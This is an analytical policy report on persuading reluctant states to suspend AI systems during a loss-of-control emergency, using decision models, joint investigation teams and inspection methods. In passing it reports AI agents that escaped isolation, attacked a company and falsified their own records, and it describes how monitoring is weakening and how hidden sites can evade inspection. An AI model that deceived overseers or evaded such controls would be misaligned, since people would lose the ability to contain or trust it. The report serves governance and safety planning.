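# Reassurance and Compensation to Win Emergency AI Suspensions from Reluctant States

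## What an emergency suspension request asks, and why a state might refuse

In an emergency AI suspension, a government orders a temporary halt to named AI models, training runs or data centers to contain a danger already under way. A government with the right powers can do this at home, but it is harder when the machines are on another state's territory.

Suppose an AI system that nobody controls is running in data centers in three countries. One of them, the requesting state, has closed its own site and asks the other two, the host states, to close theirs for two weeks. If either host refuses, the system keeps running there and can copy itself back to the other countries once their machines are turned on again, so the requesting state's shutdown achieves little unless both hosts join it. No state is reported to have made such a request yet. The existing evidence about how a government would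 answer comes from analogies, formal models and exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one such exercise, the research organization RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which players acting as senior US security officials respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

### Loss of control

The three-country case involves a loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as a situation in which nobody any longer controls one or more general-purpose AI systems and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its planning framework on the distinction between these two cases. Where recovery is impossible, a government has nothing left to order, and only the work it did beforehand is useful. A suspension request makes sense only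 when recovery is still possible, while the system depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and switch off.

Other definitions set different thresholds. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that ignored shutdown commands for one weekend would arguably meet that definition but fall well short of the safety report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition clear enough to act on, either in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency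 response. Two governments could therefore agree on the facts of an incident but disagree about whether it is an emergency.

### What a host would have to switch off

Under the narrowest request, the host's companies shut down every copy of one model while the rest of the data center keeps running. A request can also cover a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model), a whole site, or a network link. Cutting a network link leaves the machines on but disconnects the system from the outside.

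Which of these helps depends on the danger. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) separate the powers a government might need to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further tuning after the main training run). They point out that once a dangerous system exists, controls on inference become more important and controls on training less so. Inference controls are awkward for the host because they restrict the service that paying customers use.

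Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by severity. Class 0 disrupts at most a single data center. Class 1 covers specific computing clusters, cloud regions and parts of the network, and Class 2 shuts down power and production on a scale that would itself be a catastrophe. The three-country case belongs in Class 1 and is probably a mild example. Gruetzemacher doubts that an incident would often stop at two or three data centers, since a system that has spread beyond one has likely spread much further. Barnett and colleagues think that shutting down a system confined to data centers is fairly straightforward technically, but they are unsure that any method would work on one that has reached large numbers of personal computers.

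A request for a two-week shutdown is also a request that somebody search the hardware. Containment stops the system from acting, but copies may survive on the idle machines, and Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before somebody has removed them puts everyone back where they started. The request may therefore turn into one for a third week, and a careful host will consider both the search and the possible extension.

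An emergency suspension covers particular systems for days or weeks, and the host state must decide while the evidence is still coming in. People easily confuse it with a negotiated pause in AI development, which limits what every participant may build for months or years and gives the parties time to negotiate verification before it begins.

The two can follow one another, though. Barnett and colleagues describe a plan, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments first deal with an acute emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute, meaning the chips, data centers and electricity that AI runs on. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) contains a hypothetical story with the same sequence: a rogue system carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people, and governments shut down and delete every copy, and then negotiate limits on new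 training runs. A host that dislikes the second step has a reason to resist the first, even if it doesn't object to the two weeks themselves.

No known agreement obliges a state to comply with an emergency suspension request, so the requesting state has to win its consent. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, that most existing efforts stop at transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. The closest recent step, a US–China channel for AI incidents, was still under development in November 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The official wording from both governments quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) contains no duty to suspend anything.

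### Six motives for refusal

The host may not believe the danger is real. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome of losing control of AI, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first. Leaders also differ. By the time of the September 2026 summit in Washington, Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi Jinping had taken a more measured line, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

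Or the host may accept that something has gone wrong but suspect that the warning is a pretext for stalling a competitor or getting foreign experts close to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who obtains them can run the model). Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept verification that gives third parties access to confidential weights and training processes. A request that came with an inspection team would raise the same objection.

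A state might also refuse because of the economic cost. A closed data center earns nothing, and the hospitals, banks and software firms that rent its machines lose service. Gruetzemacher expects extreme costs to society with any Class 1 response, partly from the incident and partly from the response itself.

A state may fear falling behind if its rivals keep developing AI during the two weeks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that slow it, which is most acute when a government thinks others are not adopting comparable measures. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the US and China as competing for a form of AI that would give the winner an advantage no rival could match. On that view, even a short stop looks like a serious setback.

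A government that takes the danger seriously may still refuse because of sovereignty or domestic politics. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, and a state with its own emergency procedures may insist on using them rather than take instructions from abroad. In exercises with senior German, Dutch and French officials, which Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, acting against an AI developer that the state had funded meant admitting a failure of governance and suffering political and economic damage. The scenario involved criminals misusing a model, not a runaway system, but the embarrassment would be much the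 same.

The last motive is the wish to capture the system. An AI that has escaped its developers has shown remarkable ability, and a host state with a working copy on its territory may prefer to study or use it rather than switch it off. This motive has the weakest support of the six. It follows from the rivalry that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, but no known case supports it.

### The host's decision as a sum

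These motives pull on different parts of one calculation. The host complies if

q·r·H + T ≥ C + x·E + A + V

The left side is what the host gains by suspending, and the right side is what it gives up. The baseline figures in the table are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and are not estimates for any real state. Money is in billions of dollars.

| Term | Meaning | Baseline | Motive it reflects |
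|---|---|---|---|
| q | the host's credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1) that the danger is real | 0.05 | disbelief; suspicion of a pretext |
| r | share of the harm that the host's own suspension averts | 0.2 | |
| H | harm to the host if the danger is real | 1,000 | |
| T | transfers the host receives | 0 | |
| C | cost of suspending, including secrets exposed | 15 | economic cost |
| x | chance that others exploit the pause | 0.3 | fear of falling behind; suspicion of a pretext |
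| E | the host's loss if they do | 100 | fear of falling behind |
| A | political cost of complying | 0 | sovereignty and domestic politics |
| V | value of keeping or capturing the system | 0 | wish to capture the system |

The benefit of complying is 0.05 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 10. The cost is 15 + 0.3 × 100 = 45, which is 4.5 times the benefit, so the host refuses.

The host refuses even with A and V at zero, so neither wounded pride nor greed for the system plays a part. Fear that others will exploit the pause accounts for 30 of the 45, so this host would refuse even if the shutdown itself involved no loss.

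The figure for C is somewhat high for a few sites. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital worldwide in 2026, or about $20 billion every two weeks. Capital spending is a poor measure of lost output, but it gives a sense of scale. A figure of 15 is plausible if the suspension takes down cloud services that much of the host's economy relies on, or if exposed secrets account for a good part of the total. Secrets may well account for that much. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), rivalry makes states less willing to share assessments and vulnerabilities and gives them reason to hide strategically relevant capabilities.

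The left side is open to question on two points. H counts only harm to the host, so a government can rationally refuse under this rule even when the world as a whole loses a great deal. The figure of 1,000 also assumes a severe but bounded disaster. Someone who takes extinction seriously would set H many times higher, and a credence of 5% would then be ample reason to comply. Much of the disagreement between a frightened requesting state and a calm host could come from the values they assign to H, even if they agree about q.

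The share r is hard to estimate for a different reason: it depends on what the other host does. If the system can survive on any one site, a state that suspends alone averts almost nothing, while the last state to join may avert nearly everything. Each host therefore has a reason to wait for the other. The baseline value of 0.2 is a compromise between the two extremes.

The rule also treats a government as a single decision-maker. In practice, one ministry would bear C while another worries about H, and the ministry with the more forceful minister may prevail.

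### Reassurance, compensation and coercion

A requesting state that wants a different answer can try to change the host's sum in three ways.

Reassurance means steps that convince the host its compliance will not be used against it. It mainly affects x, E, and the part of C that comes from exposed secrets. It can also raise q, since a host that no longer suspects a trick has less reason to discount the warning.

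Compensation, T in the rule, is money or goods that offset the host's losses from complying. It does not change the host's beliefs. A government that thinks the warning is false can still take the money and close the site if the sum is large enough to outweigh its fear of what rivals will do in the meantime.

Coercion penalizes refusal. The rule has no term for it, but a threat would appear as an extra amount on the left, equal to the penalty the host avoids by complying. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy*, as summarized by Barnett and colleagues, proposes that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to prevent destabilizing advances. Gruetzemacher notes that containing a system entrenched across borders will take either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty, which leaves coercion if the host cannot be persuaded or paid. The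 line between compensation and coercion can blur, since offering new aid for a shutdown is compensation but threatening to cut off the same amount of existing aid is coercion. The host's public will still notice the difference. Giving way to a threat raises A, and a host that already suspected a pretext will take the threat as confirmation.

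## Joint technical teams to establish whether the danger is real

In the worked example, the host thinks there is only a 5% chance that the warning is true, and a joint technical team would try to change that estimate. Such a team consists of experts from the requesting and host states who examine the same evidence of danger and tell both governments what they found. They try to establish whether an AI system is running outside anyone's control and could do serious harm. Inspectors, who need different access, separately check whether the host has then switched off its machines.

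### What the team would examine

The team would probably start with logs, which list what programs did on a machine, and network traces, which list which machines exchanged data. With both, it could work out whether the same system is active in two countries. With a copy of the model, the team could also test its capabilities. If the copy repeated the dangerous behavior in a sealed test environment, the host's experts would no longer have to trust anyone's records. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, wants outsiders to have similar access after incidents at AI companies. They would be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents of the same kind.

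The closest thing to a joint team so far is an investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 joined in, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers onto its premises for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked from some 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files. Although there was no second state to satisfy, the attack was over, and the company wanted them there, the researchers still ran into most of the problems that a joint team would face.

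Whoever holds the evidence chooses what to hand over. During the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not get a much broader set until the third visit. To check how complete that set was, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic. A joint team could do the same by matching the requesting state's records against records that the host collects itself. The host is well placed to collect them because the system is running in its own data centers.

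The AI may also have tampered with the evidence. At OpenAI, the agents had falsified small parts of some records. The fakes the researchers found were easy to spot, but they could not rule out having missed better ones. If the states are rivals, the host's experts might also find an altered file and be unable to tell whether the AI or the requesting state had altered it.

The researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Reproducing dangerous behavior is also risky. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one evaluation took sustained action against real people. It resumed most of its testing only after tightening its security, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Somebody could also steal a copy sent to a test site, or one of the governments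 on the team could decide to keep it.

The requesting state also has secrets to protect. It may know about the system in the host's data center because its spies are reading the host's network traffic, in which case sharing that traffic as proof of the danger would reveal the spying. Records of an escape are also sensitive because they show which software flaws the system used. According to The Decoder, the agents at OpenAI got out through a previously unknown flaw. Until someone fixes such a flaw, the records could help an attacker repeat the escape.

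The transcripts were also long, often millions of tokens (word fragments), so the researchers delegated most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues caught these agents making errors and could not rule out that they had lied. American and Chinese experts would have even more to argue about when choosing a model to do the reading.

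This kind of evidence may be getting scarcer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reports that several properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening. For instance, models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. In the technical report behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. The investigators at OpenAI relied on written reasoning to work out why agents had joined the attack. A team examining a later model might have a full record of its actions but little idea of the reasons for them, which would make it harder to tell an accident from an attack someone had ordered.

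### Why it matters who wrote the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the host multiplies its old odds that the danger is real by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the danger is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose the host starts with a 5% credence that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19, and a rival sends it a dossier. The host thinks the rival would very probably send one if the danger were real (0.9), but might well send one anyway to stall a competitor (0.45). The dossier is twice as likely if the danger is real, so the host's credence rises to about 9.5%. Suppose instead that a joint team reports a danger. The host's own experts have seen the evidence and would seldom sign a false alarm, so the probability of such a report might be 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.04 if it is not. The report is 20 times as likely if the danger is real, so the host's credence rises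 from 5% to about 51%.

The table uses these credences in the host's calculation from the worked example, where suspending costs the host $45 billion. The probabilities are also illustrative.

| Evidence | P if danger is real | P if not | Likelihood ratio | Host's new credence | Benefit of suspending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's dossier | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2 | 9.5% | 19 |
| Joint finding of danger | 0.8 | 0.04 | 20 | 51% | 103 |
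| Joint finding of danger, but the rival may have planted evidence | 0.8 | 0.19 | 4.2 | 18% | 36 |
| Joint finding of no danger | 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 1.1% | 2 |

The host changes its mind once it puts the probability that the danger is real above 22.5%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.5. The rival's dossier falls well short of that ratio and the joint finding easily exceeds it, even though both could rest on the same log files. A longer or more detailed dossier would not help much, because the host distrusts the rival's motives.

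In the third row, the host trusts the experts but not all of their material. It thinks that if there were no danger, there would be a one-in-five chance that the requesting state had planted evidence as convincing as the real thing. That doubt alone lowers the ratio from 20 to about 4, and the host refuses again. The team therefore has a strong reason to start with the host's own machines, where the requesting state has had the least opportunity to plant anything.

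Terms of access can also lower the ratio. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement, though Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced judgment calls during drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the terms and asked for access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. A joint team working with its host's permission would feel the same pressure to keep the host happy.

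An honest team may also leave the host less convinced of the danger. By the host's own figures, the team has only about an 8% chance of reporting a danger, and if it reports none, the host's estimate of the probability of danger falls from 5% to about 1%. A requesting state that believes its warning can accept this risk because it expects the team to confirm the danger. A state that is bluffing would get the team's support only 4% of the time, unless it can plant evidence. The offer of a joint team is therefore some evidence of sincerity even before the team starts work.

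The skeptical host also gains from the team. There is about an 8% chance that the host will learn something that makes suspension worth $103 billion to it, at a cost of $45 billion. Otherwise it carries on as before. The chance of that $58 billion net gain is worth about 0.078 × $58 billion ≈ $4.5 billion. If the secrets the team would see are worth less than that to the host, it should let the team in, even though it expects them to find nothing.

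### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's exercise gives some idea of how much a government's response depends on who it thinks is responsible. Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Fifty people took part: seven current or former senior US officials, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the twelve players in the third run were analysts, while the fourth run had only current or former officials.

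Each run lasted two hours. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that similar attacks were happening around the world, but not who was responsible. In the second turn, set one week later, they learned that AI agents that nobody controlled had carried out the attack, had spread through systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents' motives remained unknown.

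The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war, which called for a response strong enough to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's quick cooperation to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading. They saw no way to hedge, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait and ask for its close help at the same time.

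The players did find some steps worth taking no matter who was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. In all four runs, they also thought it would be useful to have already set up a back channel to China about rogue AI. They wanted a way to analyze AI models and attribute attacks quickly, but were unsure what form it should take, since most of the people with the right skills work for private companies.

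All this suggests strong demand for what a joint team would produce, but the exercise provides little evidence about whether a team could produce it. The second turn gave the players the answer, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a foreign expert or a disputed log file. Most importantly, it was an American exercise in which nobody played China or any other host state, so it gives no evidence of how Beijing would treat a warning from Washington. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs, and they report themes from the discussions without counting how many players held each view.

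The exercise points to a timing problem. A joint team would be most useful in the first week, when nobody knows who is responsible. But China is a suspect during that week, and players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive responses. A US government inclined to respond aggressively might not invite Chinese experts to look at its logs.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

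The United States and the Soviet Union examined a disputed technical question together in 1988, though they had much more time. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited their underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. US analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves, using a formula derived largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan weakens them less, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. When analysts applied the formula to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska, they got 300 kilotons.

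The analysts knew they had to correct for this. But according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), a US Air Force review panel in 1977 recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Soviet tests near the limit therefore tended to look like violations, and from 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" cheating. A reading above the limit was weak evidence of cheating, because it was fairly probable even if the Soviets were complying.

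At the Washington summit of December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site, according to a US statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). *Nevada A-Blast Set*, a Los Angeles Times preview of the first explosion, reported that technicians from both countries had been working together in Nevada since April 1988. Each side was to try two methods, seismic measurement and CORRTEX, and share the data. CORRTEX, which the Americans preferred, measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried about ten meters from the bomb. A photograph in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* shows airmen securing 130,000 pounds of equipment for the flight to the Soviet site.

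The Nevada explosion, on August 17, embarrassed the Americans. Van der Vink and Paine cite press figures in which CORRTEX put the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while the Soviet seismic reading was 140. US officials insisted that the test had been within the limit. They may well have been right, since CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30%, but by the same reasoning the Soviet tests they had been complaining about may have been within it too. In 1990 the US government softened its charge of "likely" violations to a statement about what "past evidence suggested". According to the James Martin Center's *Lab-to-Lab*, the experiment also helped the two sides agree on how to verify the treaty, which came into force that year. The center's *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical delegation in Nevada, as saying that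 the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

It's less clear that the measurements changed anyone's mind. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the technical dispute was largely a cover for the Reagan and Bush administrations, which did not want further limits on testing and found it useful to keep arguing about verification. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site, so he was hardly a neutral observer. But he and van der Vink also quote a former Pentagon official who described the same strategy. After the second explosion, at Semipalatinsk on September 14, Washington announced that the experiments had shown its preferred method to be effective and that the Soviet Union should now accept it, according to another statement in the Reagan Library. If the dispute was mostly political,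 the experiment worked because relations between the two governments were already improving, and a joint team would achieve less between governments that were looking for reasons to disagree.

### The Cheonan inquiry

The sinking of the Cheonan, a South Korean warship, is closer to an emergency. An explosion sank it on March 26, 2010, killing 46 sailors. South Korea assembled a team of 47 of its own experts and 24 from the United States, Australia, Britain, Sweden and Canada. They started with 15 possible causes and narrowed them to a moored mine or a torpedo. On May 15 a trawler brought up torpedo parts from the seabed, and five days later the team announced that a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo. A second team, with members from nine countries and observers from a neutral commission watching, reached the same conclusion. But United Nations Command's *Special investigation of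 the sinking of the Republic of Korea ship Cheonan* (2010) shows that the second team drew heavily on the first team's material.

Neither China nor Russia endorsed the finding. Russia sent its own experts to Seoul to review it, as The Moscow Times reported in *Russian Team Studies South Korean Sinking*. In July the UN Security Council condemned the attack in a statement that noted both the inquiry's conclusion and North Korea's denial, without choosing between them. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2010) noted that a Chinese Communist Party newspaper still referred to an "unexplained explosion".

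The inquiry was multinational but not joint in the sense used here, because it had no members from North Korea, China or Russia. On the day of the announcement, North Korea offered to send a group to inspect the evidence. South Korea replied that the matter should be handled through the arrangements set up under the 1953 armistice, and North Korea rejected that, according to United Nations Command. A skeptic in Beijing would probably have found the result little more convincing than a rival's dossier. It had critics elsewhere too. *Rush to Judgment* listed inconsistencies in the South Korean report and called for a new team to start over.

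Adding Chinese and Russian members might not have changed the outcome. Both governments had political reasons to shield North Korea, and the same opinion piece argued that assessing blame was not their main aim. The comparison with an AI emergency is weakest here, because China lost little by being wrong about the Cheonan. A host state that wrongly dismissed a warning about an AI system would have that system running in its own data centers, so it would have a much stronger interest in finding out the truth.

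### Whether a team could work fast enough

National AI safety institutes already employ people who could staff a joint team. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to collaborate on evaluation methods and share research findings, and in June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on AI safety. Both are between friendly countries, and neither is a joint investigation of a live incident. No institute is known to have conducted such an investigation with a counterpart from a rival state.

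Even a willing team may take too long. The Decoder reports that METR accepts a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that at least a week passed before OpenAI realized its own models had carried out the attack. The outside researchers arrived on July 29, more than two weeks after the period they were to study had ended, and published on August 26. The Cheonan inquiry took almost two months, and the first joint nuclear measurement came eight months after the Washington summit. On any of these timetables, a two-week suspension would end before the team reported.

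The host's calculation sets a rough deadline for the experts' work. After a joint finding, suspension is worth 103 to the host only if its shutdown would still avert a fifth of the harm. If the system keeps spreading while the experts work and the shutdown would avert less than about 9% of the harm, the benefit drops below 45 and the host refuses, even though it now thinks the danger is more likely real than not.

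A team can save time by asking only whether the system is running on the host's machines and whether anyone can still control it, leaving aside why it went wrong. METR expects narrower investigations to establish basic facts sooner. The researchers at OpenAI had a first report after their initial two-day visit but revised it substantially after the later visits, so a host that acts on a quick finding has to accept that the finding may change.

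The host could also isolate the suspect data centers for a few days while the team works, which would be less of a burden than the full two weeks. RAND's players listed this among the steps worth taking regardless of who was responsible. A pause that short would work only if the experts could start almost immediately, with names, visas and secure communications settled beforehand. Players in one of the RAND runs thought a rogue AI of this kind would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the experts might have to meet in person and carry their evidence by hand.

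## Inspection by neutral parties

A host that accepts the danger is real may still worry that it will be the only one to switch off its systems. In the three-country case, the requesting state says it has closed its own data center, but the two hosts have only its word for that. Neutral inspectors would visit the agreed sites in all three countries and tell each government whether the systems there are off.

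"Neutral" can mean that inspectors have no stake in what they find, that both sides have agreed to admit them, or that they cannot pass on the secrets they come across. An American and a Chinese engineer working as a pair would have a stake in the findings, but both governments might accept them because each engineer would watch the other. A Swiss engineer might have no stake in the rivalry and still carry home a detail that a spy agency would pay for. Even inspectors from third countries probably have some stake in the findings, because an AI that nobody controls threatens their countries too.

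### How inspectors could confirm a shutdown

The host starts by declaring which sites it has closed and what is in them. The declaration could follow the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to build AI far beyond human ability. Its draft treaty calls for a register of each site's chips by type, quantity and serial number, along with how the chips are connected, and gives states 120 days to compile it. A host in an emergency might have one day, so it would have to use whatever inventories its data center operators already keep.

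Inspectors then compare the inventory with what's in the building. They can check a random sample instead of every rack. If the host has removed or swapped 5% of the racks, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). But if the host has removed or swapped a single rack in a thousand, the same sample has only about a 6% chance of including it. That's a serious weakness when inspectors are looking for an escaped model, which may need only one rack to keep running.

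Power readings make up for much of this weakness. A server with eight Nvidia H100 AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts. If a running site draws 100 megawatts and the meters are accurate to 1%, the 1-megawatt error could hide about 100 such servers. Once the computers are off, lighting and alarms might draw 100 kilowatts, so the error would shrink to 1 kilowatt and a single hidden server would be detectable. Inspectors have to monitor backup generators and batteries as well as the main supply. Cooling provides a second check, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building.

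Next, the host's staff disconnect the network cables that leave the site while the inspectors watch. The inspectors put seals on the cable ends, circuit breakers and doors. A seal won't stop anyone from restarting the machines, but a broken one shows that somebody may have tried. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, relies heavily on seals. Scher and colleagues cite figures of more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities worldwide.

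Finally, some inspectors stay at the data centers throughout the two-week suspension, because a center that was shut down on Monday could be running again by Tuesday. The MIRI draft similarly requires owners to power off chips whose use nobody can verify, and requires inspectors or approved devices to continually confirm that the chips stay off. Resident inspectors are already common in other industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two at each commercial nuclear plant.

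Inspection can show that the machines are off but not that the host has given up the system, because an official could have copied the model's weights to a drive before the inspectors arrived. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, notes that it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data. Inspection therefore does little to stop a host that wants to capture the system and is willing to wait two weeks to use it.

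### Why a running site is harder to check

Closing a whole site is the easiest suspension to verify but the most expensive for the host. Shutting down only one model would cost much less, but inspectors would have to work out what the running chips are computing, and a chip looks the same whether it is running a rogue model or a weather forecast. Satellite images can show roughly how large a data center is, as Harack and colleagues point out, but not what it is computing.

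*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of verification. Each is a set of methods that, if fully developed, could check compliance without the other five.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Which programs and models the chips ran | Early versions exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them |
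| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the traffic matches the work the operator declared | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | How much computing took place | Simple meters exist; matching readings to particular work needs development |
| Whistleblower programs | Hidden sites, false declarations, tampering | Could start soon; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
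| Staff interviews | The same, through inconsistent stories | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | The same, from spies and intercepts | In use already; hard for a third party to check |

The chip features show how much work remains. Some current AI chips offer "confidential computing", which is meant to let two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. But Baker and colleagues give examples of lone researchers on small budgets defeating the security hardware of leading companies, and a government would have far more resources. If a design flaw can't be patched, the owner has to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

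Harack and colleagues propose a way to check a running site without showing inspectors its secrets. Hardware in the host's data center would record a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data was without revealing it. The host would later send the encrypted data to a separate data center that both sides had built, inspected and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the data matches the commitment, run the agreed tests and release only the results. Nobody has built such a facility. The group thinks a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable, and that the extra hardware outside the chips might take as little as several months to design and deploy. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that a cheating state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress on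 a long list of problems.

Another problem is that most of this work is about catching large training runs. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but an escaped model could run on far fewer. They think chip features and network taps might catch small-scale use of a powerful model, though sensors would probably miss it because it falls within their margin of error. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also from MIRI, proposes limiting the data flowing in and out of groups of chips. This would stop the groups from training a large model together but still let each one run a finished model efficiently, so it would not stop a model that had already escaped.

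For the next few years, a neutral inspector could confirm that a known site has been powered down but would struggle to confirm that one model has stopped at a site that is still running. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on "computational emergency detection and response" as unverifiable today and only possibly verifiable after five years of serious effort, mainly because it is hard to prove what computers are doing. A host that cuts the power avoids this problem but also cuts off its customers. One compromise is to shut down only the hall that houses the system, if that hall has its own power supply and network links and the operator can show that the system never left it.

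### Undeclared sites

Undeclared data centers are the hardest for inspectors to deal with. Even if a government shows them that a particular building is shut down, it can't prove that it has no others. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which any government or medium-sized company could easily afford.

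*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from sales records. If a host has bought 50,000 chips and inspectors find 48,000, they may not know where the other 2,000 are, but they know that a hidden site can hold no more than that, provided that the records are complete and nobody has smuggled in more. This accounting takes months to set up, so it would help little if it began on the day of the emergency.

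People who know about a hidden site might also reveal it. A secret data center needs builders, electricians and suppliers, so Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowers a full layer of verification. Harack and colleagues would not make an agreement depend on them, since a state could employ only loyal staff or keep inspectors away from witnesses. Their doubts seem especially justified here, because a security service running one captured model might need only a dozen people, while a large AI project involves hundreds.

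### The Coe–Vaynman trade-off

Even where inspection would work technically, a state may refuse to allow it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), offer an explanation that Harack and colleagues adopt as a central problem for AI agreements. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals so often build weapons when an agreement not to would save both of them money. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

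1. Two rivals would both be better off if neither armed, because weapons are expensive and each side's tend to offset the other's.
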